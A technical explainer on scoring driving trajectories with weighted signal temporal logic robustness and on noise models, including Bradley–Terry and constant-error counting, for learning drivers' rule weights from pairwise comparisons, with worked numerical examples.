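# Noise models for human comparisons scored by temporal logic robustness

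## Temporal logic robustness and pairwise comparisons

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating what a measured quantity must do over time. For example, a car must always keep at least 2 metres from a pedestrian, or must come to rest at some point in the next ten seconds. Engineers use STL to check recorded behaviour against a requirement and to design controllers that meet it. Besides a yes or no, STL gives each behaviour a number called its robustness, which is positive if the behaviour meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. The wider the margin by which the behaviour meets the requirement, the larger the number.

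In the past few years, researchers in automated driving and robotics have also used this number to model human preferences. They show people two driving behaviours at a time, ask which one they prefer, and tune the scoring until the preferred behaviours score higher. People answer inconsistently, which a score alone cannot account for, so the researchers add a noise model that turns the difference between two scores into a probability for each answer.

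### Signals and formulas

A signal, also called a trajectory here, assigns one or more real numbers to each moment in time. For a car, these might be its speed v and its distance d from the nearest pedestrian, sampled at regular steps. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced STL by adapting an existing real-time logic to continuous signals.

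The smallest formula is a predicate, a condition of the form f(signal) ≥ 0. The value of f is the predicate's margin. "Speed at most 15 m/s" becomes 15 − v ≥ 0, and a car doing 12 m/s has a margin of 3 m/s. "Not", "and" and "or" join predicates into larger formulas in the usual way. Two further operators bring in time. "Always φ" over an interval holds if φ holds at every step of the interval, and "eventually φ" holds if φ holds at one step or more. (Most papers start from a third operator, "until", and derive the other two from it.)

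The operators can be nested to express more complex requirements. "Always, for the next 7 seconds, eventually within 3 seconds, x > 0" means that, over the next 7 seconds, x never goes longer than 3 seconds without turning positive. Maler and Nickovic later gave an example from circuit testing in which a voltage-like signal must stay below 6 in absolute value at all times. Whenever a trigger rises, the signal must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

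### Min-max robustness

The standard way of scoring a trajectory comes from Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, had proposed many-valued scores of a similar kind for a related logic. The definition works from the inside of a formula outwards:

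| Formula | Robustness ρ at time t |
|---|---|
| predicate f ≥ 0 | the margin f at time t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | min(ρ(φ₁), ρ(φ₂)) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | max(ρ(φ₁), ρ(φ₂)) |
| always φ | the smallest ρ(φ) over the interval |
| eventually φ | the largest ρ(φ) over the interval |

The robustness of a conjunction is the minimum robustness of its parts, and the robustness of "always" is the minimum over time. "Or" and "eventually" use the maximum instead.

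Consider a car that must always stay at least 2 m from a pedestrian and at or below 15 m/s. The formula is "always (d − 2 ≥ 0 and 15 − v ≥ 0)". Trajectory A comes no closer than 3.5 m and peaks at 14 m/s, so its smallest margins are 1.5 m and 1.0 m/s. Trajectory B comes as close as 2.8 m but never exceeds 12 m/s, so its smallest margins are 0.8 m and 3.0 m/s. Then

ρ(A) = min(1.5, 1.0) = 1.0

ρ(B) = min(0.8, 3.0) = 0.8

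and the robustness gap Δ, the first value minus the second, is 0.2. The minimum treats metres and metres per second as bare numbers of one kind, so the choice of units can matter. The numbers are invented, but the rule is close to one in use: Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, a conference paper of May 2024, set the same 2-metre distance for a car at a simulated pedestrian crossing.

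Min-max robustness is sound, meaning that a trajectory satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, the trajectory may do either, which becomes a problem when a rule contains an equality. "The car must stop" means v = 0, whose margin, −|v|, is at most 0. Every car that obeys a stop sign would then score at most 0, however it approached the line, and nobody could rank the obedient cars by their scores. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by replacing the equality with a yes-or-no signal worth +∞ when the car is at rest and −∞ otherwise. For a car that obeys, the infinite value drops out of every minimum and the rest of the formula determines the score.

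### The critical predicate

The recursion only takes minimums and maximums, so the final number is always one predicate's margin at one time step. In *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) call that predicate and time step critical. The path to the critical predicate starts at the outermost operator and moves inwards, taking at each operator the branch that supplied the minimum or maximum. Ties can produce more than one critical predicate.

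For trajectory A, the critical predicate is the speed limit at the moment when the car is going fastest. For trajectory B, it is the distance rule at the moment when the car is closest to the pedestrian. Each trajectory's robustness depends only on its critical predicate at that moment. A's robustness would still be 1.0 if the car had stayed 10 metres from the pedestrian instead of 3.5, and B's would still be 0.8 if the car had passed at 5 m/s.

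Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, describe two aspects of this, locality and masking. Locality means that robustness depends on the signal at a single instant, and masking means that only the most extreme part of a formula contributes to it. Several research groups have proposed smooth or averaged versions of robustness that soften both, usually to make optimisation easier. Locality also seems a poor model of human judgement, since a person who watches a ten-second clip of a car sees all ten seconds.

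### Weights

Plain STL cannot express that one requirement matters more than another, or that sooner is better than later. A signal gets the same score under "eventually, within 5 steps, x > 0" whether it reaches 1 at the second step or the last. Mehdipour and colleagues also describe a car on a two-lane road with a blocked patch ahead. The car has to reach a goal in seven steps, stay in its lane and avoid the blocked patch, but no trajectory does all three. Which rule it should break depends on which matters less, and an unweighted formula does not contain that information.

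Their remedy is weighted STL (WSTL), which attaches a positive number to each part of an "and" or an "or", and to each time step under an "always" or an "eventually". The weights change a signal's score but not whether it satisfies the formula. Mehdipour and colleagues allow many ways of combining weights with values, as long as a weighted "and" has the same sign as its smallest input and a weighted "or" has the same sign as its largest.

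In their own min-max version, the weights under each operator are normalised to sum to one. For an "and", the value of each part with normalised weight p is multiplied by 1 − p if the part is satisfied and by p if it is violated, and the score is the minimum of the results. For example, suppose two rules have weights 4 and 2, which normalise to 2/3 and 1/3. A signal that satisfies both rules by 0.25 scores min(1/3 × 0.25, 2/3 × 0.25) ≈ 0.083, and one that violates both by 0.25 scores about −0.167. In both cases, the score comes from the rule with the larger weight.

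The later work on preference learning uses a simpler version, which Karagulle and colleagues set out in their 2024 article. From here on, "weighted robustness", written r, refers to this version. The value of a weighted "and" is min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂), and the value of a weighted "or" is max(w₁r₁, w₂r₂). "Always" and "eventually" multiply the value at each time step by that step's weight before taking the minimum or maximum, respectively. Predicates and negation carry no weight. When every weight is 1, weighted robustness equals ordinary robustness.

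Weights can change which predicate is critical. The 2024 article gives the example "eventually (x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0)" over four time steps, where the unweighted "and" takes the values −1, 1, 1 and 2. The fourth step determines the robustness, which is 2. The article then gives the four steps the weights 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2 and doubles the weight of y. The four values become −1.5, 0.3, 6 and 2.4, so the third step now determines the score, which is 6.

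In the simpler version, a weight can no longer be read as a rule's importance. When a trajectory satisfies two rules equally well, the rule with the smaller weight determines the minimum, but when it violates both equally badly, the rule with the larger weight does, since min(1 × −0.25, 2 × −0.25) is −0.5. Karagulle and colleagues concede in their 2024 conference paper that the size of a weight is hard to interpret, and they suggest looking at how the weights rank the trajectories.

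In the running example, if the distance rule has weight w_d, the speed rule has weight w_v, and the time steps are unweighted, then r(A) = min(1.5 w_d, 1.0 w_v) and r(B) = min(0.8 w_d, 3.0 w_v). Equal weights put A ahead, as before. With w_d = 1 and w_v = 0.5, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.8, so B is ahead. The order flips at w_v / w_d = 0.8. If a person's taste really follows this formula and they prefer A, their ratio must be above 0.8. Learning weights from comparisons means collecting many such clues.

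### Why positive weights cannot change the sign

The sign of r matches the sign of ρ at every level of the formula, which can be shown one operator at a time, working outwards from the predicates. A predicate has no weight, so its weighted and unweighted values are equal. Negation flips the sign of both. Multiplying a value by a positive weight does not change its sign. The minimum of several numbers is positive exactly when all of them are positive, and negative exactly when at least one is negative, so rescaling the inputs by positive factors cannot change the sign of the minimum. The same reasoning applies to the maximum, with positive and negative swapped. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, point out that a value of zero also stays at zero.

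This provides a safety guarantee. If trajectory C keeps to the speed limit but comes within 1.9 m of the pedestrian, its distance margin is −0.1, so r(C) = −0.1 w_d. This score approaches zero as w_d shrinks but stays negative, whereas A and B score above zero under every choice of weights. No set of answers, even one that favors reckless driving, can therefore produce weights that rank C above A.

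Ordinary preference learners give no such guarantee. The 2024 article tested two of them on a hundred stop-sign pairs in which one car obeyed the rule and the other broke it, after training on one participant's choices among obedient cars only. A choice model built on hand-made features picked the obedient car in 40% of the pairs, and a support vector machine, a standard classifier, did so in 31%. Weighted robustness picked it in every pair, as the guarantee requires. Adding fifty obedient-versus-violating pairs to the training data raised the choice model to 87% and the support vector machine to 100%, so much of the failure came from the original training data. But some drivers prefer an illegal rolling stop, and because of the guarantee, a weighted formula that forbids it cannot reproduce that preference under any weights.

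### Comparison data, and people who contradict themselves

Drivers can't be expected to write down w_d and w_v, and watching them drive is not a safe substitute, because people tend to want an automated car to drive differently from the way they drive themselves. Researchers therefore ask people to compare trajectories. The data are pairs (s⁺, s⁻), where s⁺ is the trajectory the person preferred and s⁻ is the other. For each of two driving scenarios in the 2024 article, the researchers simulated a hundred rule-abiding trajectories, formed fifty pairs whose members differed enough for a viewer to tell them apart, and showed the pairs to eight participants.

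The most direct way to use such data is to require weights under which r(s⁺) > r(s⁻) for every pair. This assumes that choice is deterministic and people always pick the trajectory with higher robustness. But if someone picks A over B, then picks B when shown the same pair twenty minutes later, the weights would have to give both r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(A). No weights can do that, nor can any other formula or scoring function, because a function returns one number per trajectory. A cycle of answers (A over B, B over C, C over A) is also impossible to satisfy, even if no question is repeated. Inconsistent answers are a practical concern. In the stop-sign scenario, the researchers asked the whole set of questions twice to measure how consistent each participant was.

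One can instead try to satisfy as many pairs as possible. The rule then tolerates contradictions, but it still doesn't predict where they are likely to occur. It predicts A over B with full certainty whether the gap is 0.0002, 0.2 or 20, though we would expect people to waver more when the options are nearly equal. Karagulle and colleagues, in their 2024 conference paper, reject error-free answers as a model of human decisions for this kind of reason, because such a model leaves out the uncertainty in people's answers.

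### The Bradley–Terry model

A probabilistic model replaces "the higher score wins" with "the higher score wins more often". The usual tool is the logistic function,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

an S-shaped curve that takes any real number to a value between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at x = 0, about 0.73 at 1, 0.88 at 2 and 0.98 at 4, and it is symmetric in the sense that σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x).

The Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives every item a utility u, a number for how much the chooser values it. The probability of choosing the first of two items is

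P(first over second) = exp(u₁) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂)) = σ(u₁ − u₂).

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(u₁) gives the second form, which depends only on the difference between the utilities. Adding 5 to both utilities therefore leaves the probability unchanged, but multiplying both by 5 turns a difference of 1 into a difference of 5 and raises a 73% preference to more than 99%.

The formula follows from a model of choice that economists call random utility. A person comparing two items forms an impression of each, equal to its utility plus a random error, u₁ + ε₁ and u₂ + ε₂, and picks the item with the larger impression. Suppose the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, for which the probability that ε ≤ x is exp(−exp(−x)). Write D for u₁ − u₂. If ε₁ = x, the first item wins when ε₂ < x + D, which has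 probability exp(−exp(−x) · exp(−D)). Averaging this over the distribution of ε₁, with the substitution z = exp(−x), gives the integral of exp(−z(1 + exp(−D))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), the logistic function of D. Normally distributed errors would give a slightly different S-curve, the probit or Thurstone model.

On this reading, utility is measured relative to the size of the error. The standard Gumbel distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a utility difference of 0.2 is small compared with the noise and a difference of 10 is much larger than it. To use a score with its own units, such as a margin in metres, a modeller has to choose how many units of noise one metre is worth. This conversion factor is called the choice sharpness, and its inverse is the temperature. The model doesn't specify the source of the error, which might be a misjudged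 distance, a lapse of attention or a change of mood, but it does assume that the error is fresh each time. If someone misjudges the same clip in the same way at every showing, their answers will be consistent, and the fitted utilities will include the misjudgement as if it were a preference.

### Who began learning STL weights from comparisons

The practice seems to have started with *Poster Abstract* (2023), which Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues from the University of Michigan and Toyota Research Institute presented at a hybrid systems conference. They used gradient-based optimisation to fit the weights to one participant's choices at a simulated stop sign. Other researchers had already learned STL weights to classify time series, and others had used pairwise questions to find out which driving rules people consider reasonable or how defensively they like to be driven. The 2024 article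 widened the study to eight participants and two scenarios. It included the Bradley–Terry model only as a rival method, with a weighted sum of signal features as its utility. In the May 2024 conference paper, the group used weighted robustness as the utility instead. The 2025 paper added rankings and demonstrations as sources of data and a method that finds the best-fitting weights exactly. The 2026 paper is about which rankings a given formula can produce. Karagulle and Ozay co-wrote all five.

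## Weighted robustness as the utility in a Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model assigns each item a utility. In their May 2024 conference paper, Karagulle and colleagues use a trajectory's weighted STL robustness as its utility. They assume that each driver has a weight valuation, possibly without being aware of it, that reflects their preferences among rule-abiding behaviours. Each answer to a comparison is then noisy evidence of that valuation.

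### From sampled weights to a posterior

The method begins by drawing M weight valuations uniformly at random, with no weight above 1. Karagulle and colleagues prove in their 2024 article that this cap doesn't rule out any ranking. They divide the weights under an inner operator by the largest of them and multiply the weight one level up by the same number, which leaves every score unchanged. They repeat this step until only the outermost operator can have weights above 1. Dividing that operator's weights by their maximum divides every score by the same number, so the trajectories stay in the same order.

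Each sampled valuation starts with probability 1/M. For a pair of trajectories s₁ and s₂, a valuation w gives the robustness gap

Δ(w) = r(s₁, w) − r(s₂, w),

and the model passes this gap through the logistic function σ to get the probability of choosing s₁:

P(s₁ over s₂ | w) = σ(Δ(w)).

Once the person has answered, Bayes' rule updates every valuation. It multiplies the old probability of w by the probability that w gave to the answer, then divides by the sum of these products over all M valuations:

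P(w | all answers) = P(new answer | w) · P(w | earlier answers) / Σ P(new answer | w′) · P(w′ | earlier answers).

A valuation's probability rises after an answer if it gave that answer a higher probability than the other valuations did on average. The method returns the valuation with the highest posterior probability, which is also the one with the highest likelihood among the M candidates because the prior is uniform. Questioning stops when one valuation passes a confidence threshold (99% in the experiments) or after a set number of questions.

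Working with a finite sample of valuations keeps the computation small. Karagulle and colleagues had 17 trajectories per scenario, and therefore 136 possible pairs, so they could compute every score under every valuation before anyone answered a question. However, a real driver's weights are almost certainly not in the sample. To measure the effect, they simulated drivers whose weights they had deliberately left out. In a pedestrian-crossing scenario, the returned valuation agreed with these drivers on 95% of the pairs they had answered and 88% of all pairs. In an overtaking scenario, the figures were 98% and 83%.

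A uniform prior over weights is also not uniform over rankings. In the running example with the pedestrian, trajectory A beats trajectory B whenever the speed weight is more than 0.8 times the distance weight. If both weights are uniform between 0 and 1, that happens 60% of the time, so the prior favours A. This bias is small, but when a formula has hundreds of time-step weights, it is hard to see which rankings the prior favours, and a few questions may not be enough to correct it.

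### One answer, worked through

Suppose the sample contains only two valuations. The first gives distance and speed a weight of 1 each, and the second halves the speed weight. These invented numbers illustrate the procedure above.

| | Equal weights (1, 1) | Halved speed weight (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| r(A) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| r(B) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gap Δ | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| P(A over B) | 0.550 | 0.426 |
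| Posterior after the answer "A" | 0.564 | 0.436 |

The two prior probabilities of one half cancel, so the posterior probability of equal weights is 0.550 / (0.550 + 0.426) = 0.564. The answer is only weak evidence for equal weights, since a driver with the halved speed weight would also have said "A" 43% of the time.

Eighteen such answers in a row, all "A", would be needed to raise the probability of equal weights above 99%. A driver who really had equal weights would not give such a run, because the model gives them a 45% chance of answering "B" each time. With those "B" answers included, reaching 99% would take about 150 questions. Karagulle and colleagues avoid this by scaling up the outermost weights, which enlarges all the gaps without changing the ranking.

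If the driver says "A" and later says "B" to an identical pair, the posterior for equal weights falls back to 0.503. Hard constraints would have ruled out every valuation. In the Bradley–Terry model, the two answers nearly cancel, but equal weights stay slightly ahead because their gap of 0.2 is closer to zero than the other valuation's gap of −0.3. Contradictory answers therefore count as evidence for valuations under which the two trajectories score almost the same. The method never asks the same question twice, so contradictions can only arise across several pairs.

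### Choosing the next question

The paper's main aim was to shorten the questionnaire, which participants in the group's earlier study had found burdensome. After each answer, the method picks the unused pair with the largest expected information gain, meaning the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights. This drop can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely valuations. For the pair A and B in the table, the expected gain is only about 0.011 bits, but it would be about 0.87 bits if the gaps were 4 and −4 instead of 0.2 and −0.3. The method therefore tends to pick pairs on which the remaining candidates disagree strongly.

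In 100 simulated runs with error-free answers, the median number of questions was 10 in both scenarios when the method chose the questions. When they were chosen at random, the median was 25.5 for the pedestrian crossing and 24 for overtaking. Both ways of choosing questions led to the right valuation in at least 98% of runs. A few long pedestrian runs raised the average for the method's own questions to 18.

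This way of choosing questions favours pairs with wide gaps in weighted robustness under the plausible valuations. Under the noise model, people should answer those pairs reliably. The answers are therefore useful for finding weights, but they are a poor test of how people behave when two trajectories are nearly equal.

### What the model takes for granted

Multiplying one choice probability per answer is correct only if the answers are independent given the weights. Fatigue, a lasting misperception, or a driver changing their mind halfway through about what matters would violate this assumption. Each of the 17 trajectories appears in 16 of the 136 possible pairs, so someone who misjudges the distance in one clip can repeat the error in several answers. The update would count each repetition as independent evidence. Two answers as informative as the "A" above would raise the probability of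 equal weights from 0.5 to 0.625, even if both came from the same misjudgement.

The model also assumes that errors become rarer as the gap grows. The chance of choosing the lower-scoring trajectory is 45% at a gap of 0.2, 27% at a gap of 1 and 2% at a gap of 4. Karagulle and colleagues want the gap to represent how decisive the person is about that question. This is plausible for a hesitant viewer comparing similar clips, but less so for someone who presses the wrong button. At a gap of 10, the modeled chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 22,000, so one slip can effectively rule out the correct valuation.

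The same assumption is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's comparisons of their outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the usual approach fits all the answers with one fixed sharpness, and proposes varying the sharpness for each comparison according to how far the answer can be trusted. Nobody seems to have tried this with robustness scores.

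Finally, the model gives each trajectory a single utility, regardless of which trajectory it is compared with. Together with the logistic function, this links the probabilities for different pairs. If a driver picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that the driver picks A over C 88% of the time. A single utility also excludes effects of the pairing itself. For example, two clips that differ only in how hard the car brakes may draw a viewer's attention to braking, which the same viewer would have ignored in another pair.

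A driver also cannot say that two trajectories are incomparable, for example because one is gentler and the other leaves more room. The closest the model comes is a gap of zero, which represents indifference and predicts a coin flip. *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by letting experts label a pair as incomparable when neither trajectory dominates the other.

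### Logistic or normal errors

A link is a function that turns a gap into a probability. The logistic function is one choice, and a close alternative is the probit link of the Thurstone model, which assumes normal errors. If both curves have the same slope at a gap of zero, the probit probability is Φ(0.627 Δ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the worked example, the probit link gives probabilities of 0.550 and 0.425, and the posterior is still 0.564. The curves are never more than about 0.018 apart, so it would take hundreds of answers to tell which one a person follows, even with well-chosen gaps and a known scale. The important difference is in the tails, where an answer against a gap of 10 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the logistic link and about 2 in 10 billion under the probit link. An occasional blunder therefore affects the posterior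 much less under the logistic link. For a short questionnaire, this is a better reason to choose the logistic link than any claim about the true distribution of human error.

The logistic form can also be justified without reference to error distributions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) considers a person who is satisfied if their choices are, on average, within ε of the best available utility. Among the choice probabilities that meet this standard, it selects those with the greatest entropy because they add the fewest assumptions about the person. These probabilities have the logistic form, which becomes less sharp as ε grows.

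In a pairwise comparison, the standard alone fixes the probability of each choice. If the gap Δ is more than 2ε, the person uses the whole allowance by choosing the worse option with probability ε/Δ, which falls much more slowly than the logistic error rate as Δ grows. The argument gives a single sharpness for every pair only if the allowance applies to the average loss over the whole questionnaire. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several such justifications but still argues for exploring alternatives, because people's departures from perfect choice have more structure than a single noise parameter can capture.

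### A guarantee about ranking, not about choice

Positive weights cannot change the sign of robustness, so no learned valuation ranks a violating trajectory above a satisfying one. But the probability of choosing the satisfying trajectory may be only slightly above one half. Suppose one car passes the pedestrian at 2.05 m and another at 1.95 m, with the distance rule critical and its weight equal to 1. Their scores are 0.05 and −0.05, so the model gives the legal pass a probability of σ(0.1) = 0.525 and the illegal pass a probability of 0.475.

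The logistic function depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of zero has no special role. Two legal passes scoring 0.15 and 0.05 also give a probability of 0.525. The sign guarantee adds only that a satisfying trajectory is preferred to a violating one with probability above one half. This holds under every valuation, and therefore on average over the posterior, but the probability can be arbitrarily close to one half. Scaling up the weights moves it further from one half, though no finite scale makes it 1.

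A probability of 0.525 describes people reasonably well, because hardly anyone watching a video could tell 2.05 m from 1.95 m. The 2 m threshold comes from regulation rather than perception.

Safety depends on whether a system uses the ranking or the probabilities. A controller that picks the trajectory with the highest weighted robustness will choose a satisfying one whenever one is available. Karagulle and colleagues call their framework provably safe because a violating trajectory can never score higher than a satisfying one, and they are right about the ranking. A car that instead imitated human choices by sampling from the predicted probabilities would take the 1.95 m pass almost half the time in this pair. The guarantee also applies only to the signal as recorded. In one participant's learned ranking, a trajectory dropped from fourth place to last when the researchers added a little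 random noise to it, because the noisy version broke the rules. They present this as a strength, since the ranking responds to violations, but sensor noise could also make a legal manoeuvre appear to break the rules and drop in the ranking.

The guarantee doesn't cover the order among violations either. A driver who prefers B to A would rather have a slower car than a wider gap to the pedestrian, and the model represents this preference with a low speed weight, such as 0.5. If every available trajectory breaks a rule, that low weight makes speeding the lesser violation, since exceeding the limit by 1 m/s scores −0.5 while passing 1 m too close scores −1. So a driver who preferred low speed among legal trajectories gets a formula that penalizes speeding less. The order of violations shouldn't be read as the driver's opinion, because none of their answers concerned illegal trajectories.

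### When someone prefers the violation

Participants in the conference paper's study compare only trajectories that satisfy the formula, so they can't choose an illegal one. A less careful questionnaire might include an illegal trajectory, such as a rolling stop, which some drivers do prefer. Under the logistic model, choosing it over a legal trajectory has a probability below one half for every valuation. That answer reduces the likelihood of a valuation least when the two scores are close under it.

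Trajectory C from earlier keeps to the speed limit but comes within 1.9 m of the pedestrian, and it scores −0.1 under both valuations in the table. C scores 1.1 less than A with equal weights and 0.6 less with the halved speed weight, so the probability of choosing C over A is 0.250 under the former and 0.354 under the latter. If the driver who chose A over B now chooses C over A, the posterior probability of equal weights drops from 0.564 to 0.477. The halved speed weight is then the more likely valuation, although it ranks B above A and the driver chose A in the only comparison between two legal trajectories.

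C still ranks last, as the guarantee requires, but the driver's preference for an illegal pass has changed the order of the legal ones. This change is unjustified because neither valuation can reproduce the driver's answer, and halving the speed weight improves the fit only by shrinking A's lead over C. Counting correctly ordered pairs, as Karagulle and colleagues do in their 2024 article, avoids this problem. Every valuation misorders any pair in which the person preferred the violation, so such pairs cannot affect which valuation scores highest.

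Rules with a yes-or-no value cause a different failure. In the 2024 article, a car that never stops scores −∞. The probability of choosing that car over one that stops and has a finite score is exactly zero under every valuation. If someone chooses it anyway, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the posterior is undefined. An implementation would have to catch such an answer before the update. It is safest to leave trajectories that violate the rule out of the questionnaire, and to treat any stated preference for them as disagreement with the rule, which the weights cannot express.

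### Other models that combine logic and preferences

As of October 2026, no other published model seems to use weighted robustness as the utility in a choice likelihood. The closest is the rival Bradley–Terry model in the 2024 article, for which Karagulle and colleagues used hand-made features that included unweighted robustness and five frequency bands of the signal. The coefficient on robustness could be negative, and the other features could outweigh it. A choice model that includes robustness therefore doesn't necessarily respect the rules, as this one's poor result on the stop-sign pairs showed.

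The group's later work took other directions. *4C* (Karagulle, Valdez Calderon and Ozay, 2024) combined pairwise preferences with driving demonstrations and used weighted STL to build a controller. In the 2025 paper, Karagulle and colleagues kept the same weighted robustness but dropped the choice probabilities and searched for the weights that order the most pairs correctly.

Other papers use logic and comparisons differently. In *RLAF* (2025), an automaton, a simple machine that tracks progress through a task, replaces the person and produces the preferences that train a reward model, so there is no human error to model. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) studies preferences between temporal goals, whereas the models above score individual trajectories against one fixed formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through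 Distinguishing Queries* (2026) recovers an unknown formula from a teacher who labels single traces and answers questions in plain language.

In a related 2025 conference paper on model predictive control, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the likelihood that a person prefers one trajectory to another, then use it as the controller's objective. They learn this objective from the comparisons, whereas a weighted STL formula fixes in advance which trajectories count as acceptable.

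## Counting, margin and constant-error objectives

The Bradley–Terry model uses the size of the robustness gap. Other ways of fitting the weights use only the gap's sign, or its sign and a minimum size. For an answered pair, the gap is Δ = r(s⁺) − r(s⁻), the preferred trajectory's score minus the other's. A positive gap means that the weights reproduce the answer.

### Counting correctly ordered pairs

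In their 2024 article, Karagulle and colleagues look for a valuation, with no weight above 1, that gives as many pairs as possible a positive gap, so a tie counts as a failure. If some valuation orders every pair correctly, the solution does too.

The count depends only on how the weights rank the trajectories, so applying any increasing function to all the scores doesn't change it. A modeller therefore doesn't need to choose a temperature.

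The drawback is that many valuations share the best count. In the running example, if the only answer is "A over B", every valuation with w_v / w_d above 0.8 achieves it. That includes a ratio of 0.81, where A and B almost tie, and a ratio of 1.5, where A is well ahead. Also, a small change to the weights usually leaves the order unchanged, so the count's slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient methods can't use it to improve the weights.

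### The constant-error model

Counting is the maximum-likelihood rule for a simple noise model. In this model, a person has a true valuation, and each recorded answer contradicts the order given by that valuation with probability η, independently of the other answers. The flip rate η is below one half and is the same for every pair.

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study how to recover an order from a single unreliable comparison of each pair. They note that if every comparison is correct with the same probability, the ranking with the fewest upsets is the maximum-likelihood ranking. Their items can take any order, whereas a weighted formula can produce only some orders. Neither their paper nor the 2024 article applies the argument to weighted STL, but the derivation is short. If a valuation w produces no ties and misorders k of the n pairs, then

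P(answers | w) = η^k · (1 − η)^(n − k)

log P(answers | w) = n log(1 − η) − k log((1 − η)/η).

The first term is the same for every valuation. Because η is below one half, log((1 − η)/η) is positive, so the likelihood is highest where k is smallest. This holds for any such η, so we can find the best weights without knowing its value.

The flip rate η affects how strongly the number of correctly ordered pairs favors one valuation over another. Each extra correctly ordered pair multiplies the likelihood by (1 − η)/η, which is 9 when η is 10% and 1.5 when η is 40%. If one valuation orders 46 of 50 pairs correctly and another orders 44, the first has 81 times the likelihood of the second at η = 10%, but only 2.25 times at η = 40%.

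The constant-error model also treats contradictions differently from the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example, the two candidate valuations were equal weights and a halved speed weight. With η at 10%, the answer "A" raises the probability of equal weights from 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 0.564 under Bradley–Terry. If the driver then answers "B" to the same pair, the two answers cancel and the probability returns to 0.5, whereas under Bradley–Terry it ended at 0.503.

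Counting doesn't require a constant error rate. If the rate varies from pair to pair but stays below one half, as it does under Bradley–Terry, the true weights still have the highest expected count, because reversing the order of any pair replaces a probability above one half with one below it. But counting is then no longer maximum likelihood. An answer about two nearly equal trajectories is weak evidence, and counting gives it the same weight as an answer about two very different ones.

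Braverman and Mossel also show that, with high probability, the ranking that agrees with the most answers places each of the n items within a constant times log n places of its true position. Neighbours in the true order can easily swap, since only one noisy answer compares them directly. The result assumes an answer for every pair, but the participants in the 2024 study judged only 50 of the 4,950 possible pairs among a hundred trajectories, so most of the order has to come from the formula.

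### A smooth stand-in for the count

To use gradient methods, Karagulle and colleagues replace the count in their 2024 article with a sum of smooth terms. Each pair contributes

1 / (1 + exp(M(Δ − ε))),

which is close to 1 for a misordered pair and close to 0 for a correctly ordered one. They also replace the exact minimum and maximum with smooth versions.

The number M sets how steep the step is. The loss falls from 0.88 to 0.12 as the gap rises from 2/M below ε to 2/M above it. If M is 100, that stretch is only 0.04 wide, and the loss is almost flat outside it, so a badly misordered pair has almost no influence on the direction of the search. The researchers describe M only as large. Lowering it was one of the remedies they tried when the search had trouble converging, although a lower M makes the loss approximate the count less closely.

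The shift ε, set to 0.01 in the paper, discourages ties. Without it, the loss for a tie is exactly 0.5. With this shift and M = 100, the loss for a tie is 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.5 only when the preferred trajectory leads by 0.01.

Unlike the count, this loss depends on the scale of the weights. Making every score ten times larger has the same effect as making M ten times larger and ε ten times smaller. The article therefore adds a penalty, log(1 + θ exp(‖w‖² − ‖w_init‖²)), where w_init is the starting valuation and θ is 0.01. This term does not penalize shrinking the weights, and at this setting the squared length of the weight vector can grow by about 5 before the penalty equals the loss from one misordered pair.

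The formula differs from the Bradley–Terry negative log-likelihood, although both use a logistic function. If ε is 0 and M equals the choice sharpness β, each term of the formula is the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer the person did not give. The negative log-likelihood instead sums log(1 + exp(−βΔ)), which is the negative log of the probability of the answer they did give. Each term of the formula is therefore at most 1, while a term of the negative log-likelihood grows roughly in proportion to the size of a gap in the wrong direction.

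No other choice model has the surrogate as its negative log-likelihood either. The probabilities of the two answers would have to be proportional to exp(−c × loss) for some positive c and add up to 1 at every gap, so the two exponentials would need the same sum at every gap. With ε = 0, that sum is 2 exp(−c/2) at a gap of zero and 1 + exp(−c) at a very large gap, and these are never equal for positive c.

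The table compares the losses for a single pair at illustrative values of M. It uses ε = 0.01, β = 1 for the logistic loss, and a margin of 1 for the hinge loss, which is explained below.

| Gap Δ | Count (misordered = 1) | Surrogate, M = 10 | Surrogate, M = 100 | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.049 | 4.0 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.289 | 0.000 | 0.644 | 0.9 |
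| 3 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.0 |

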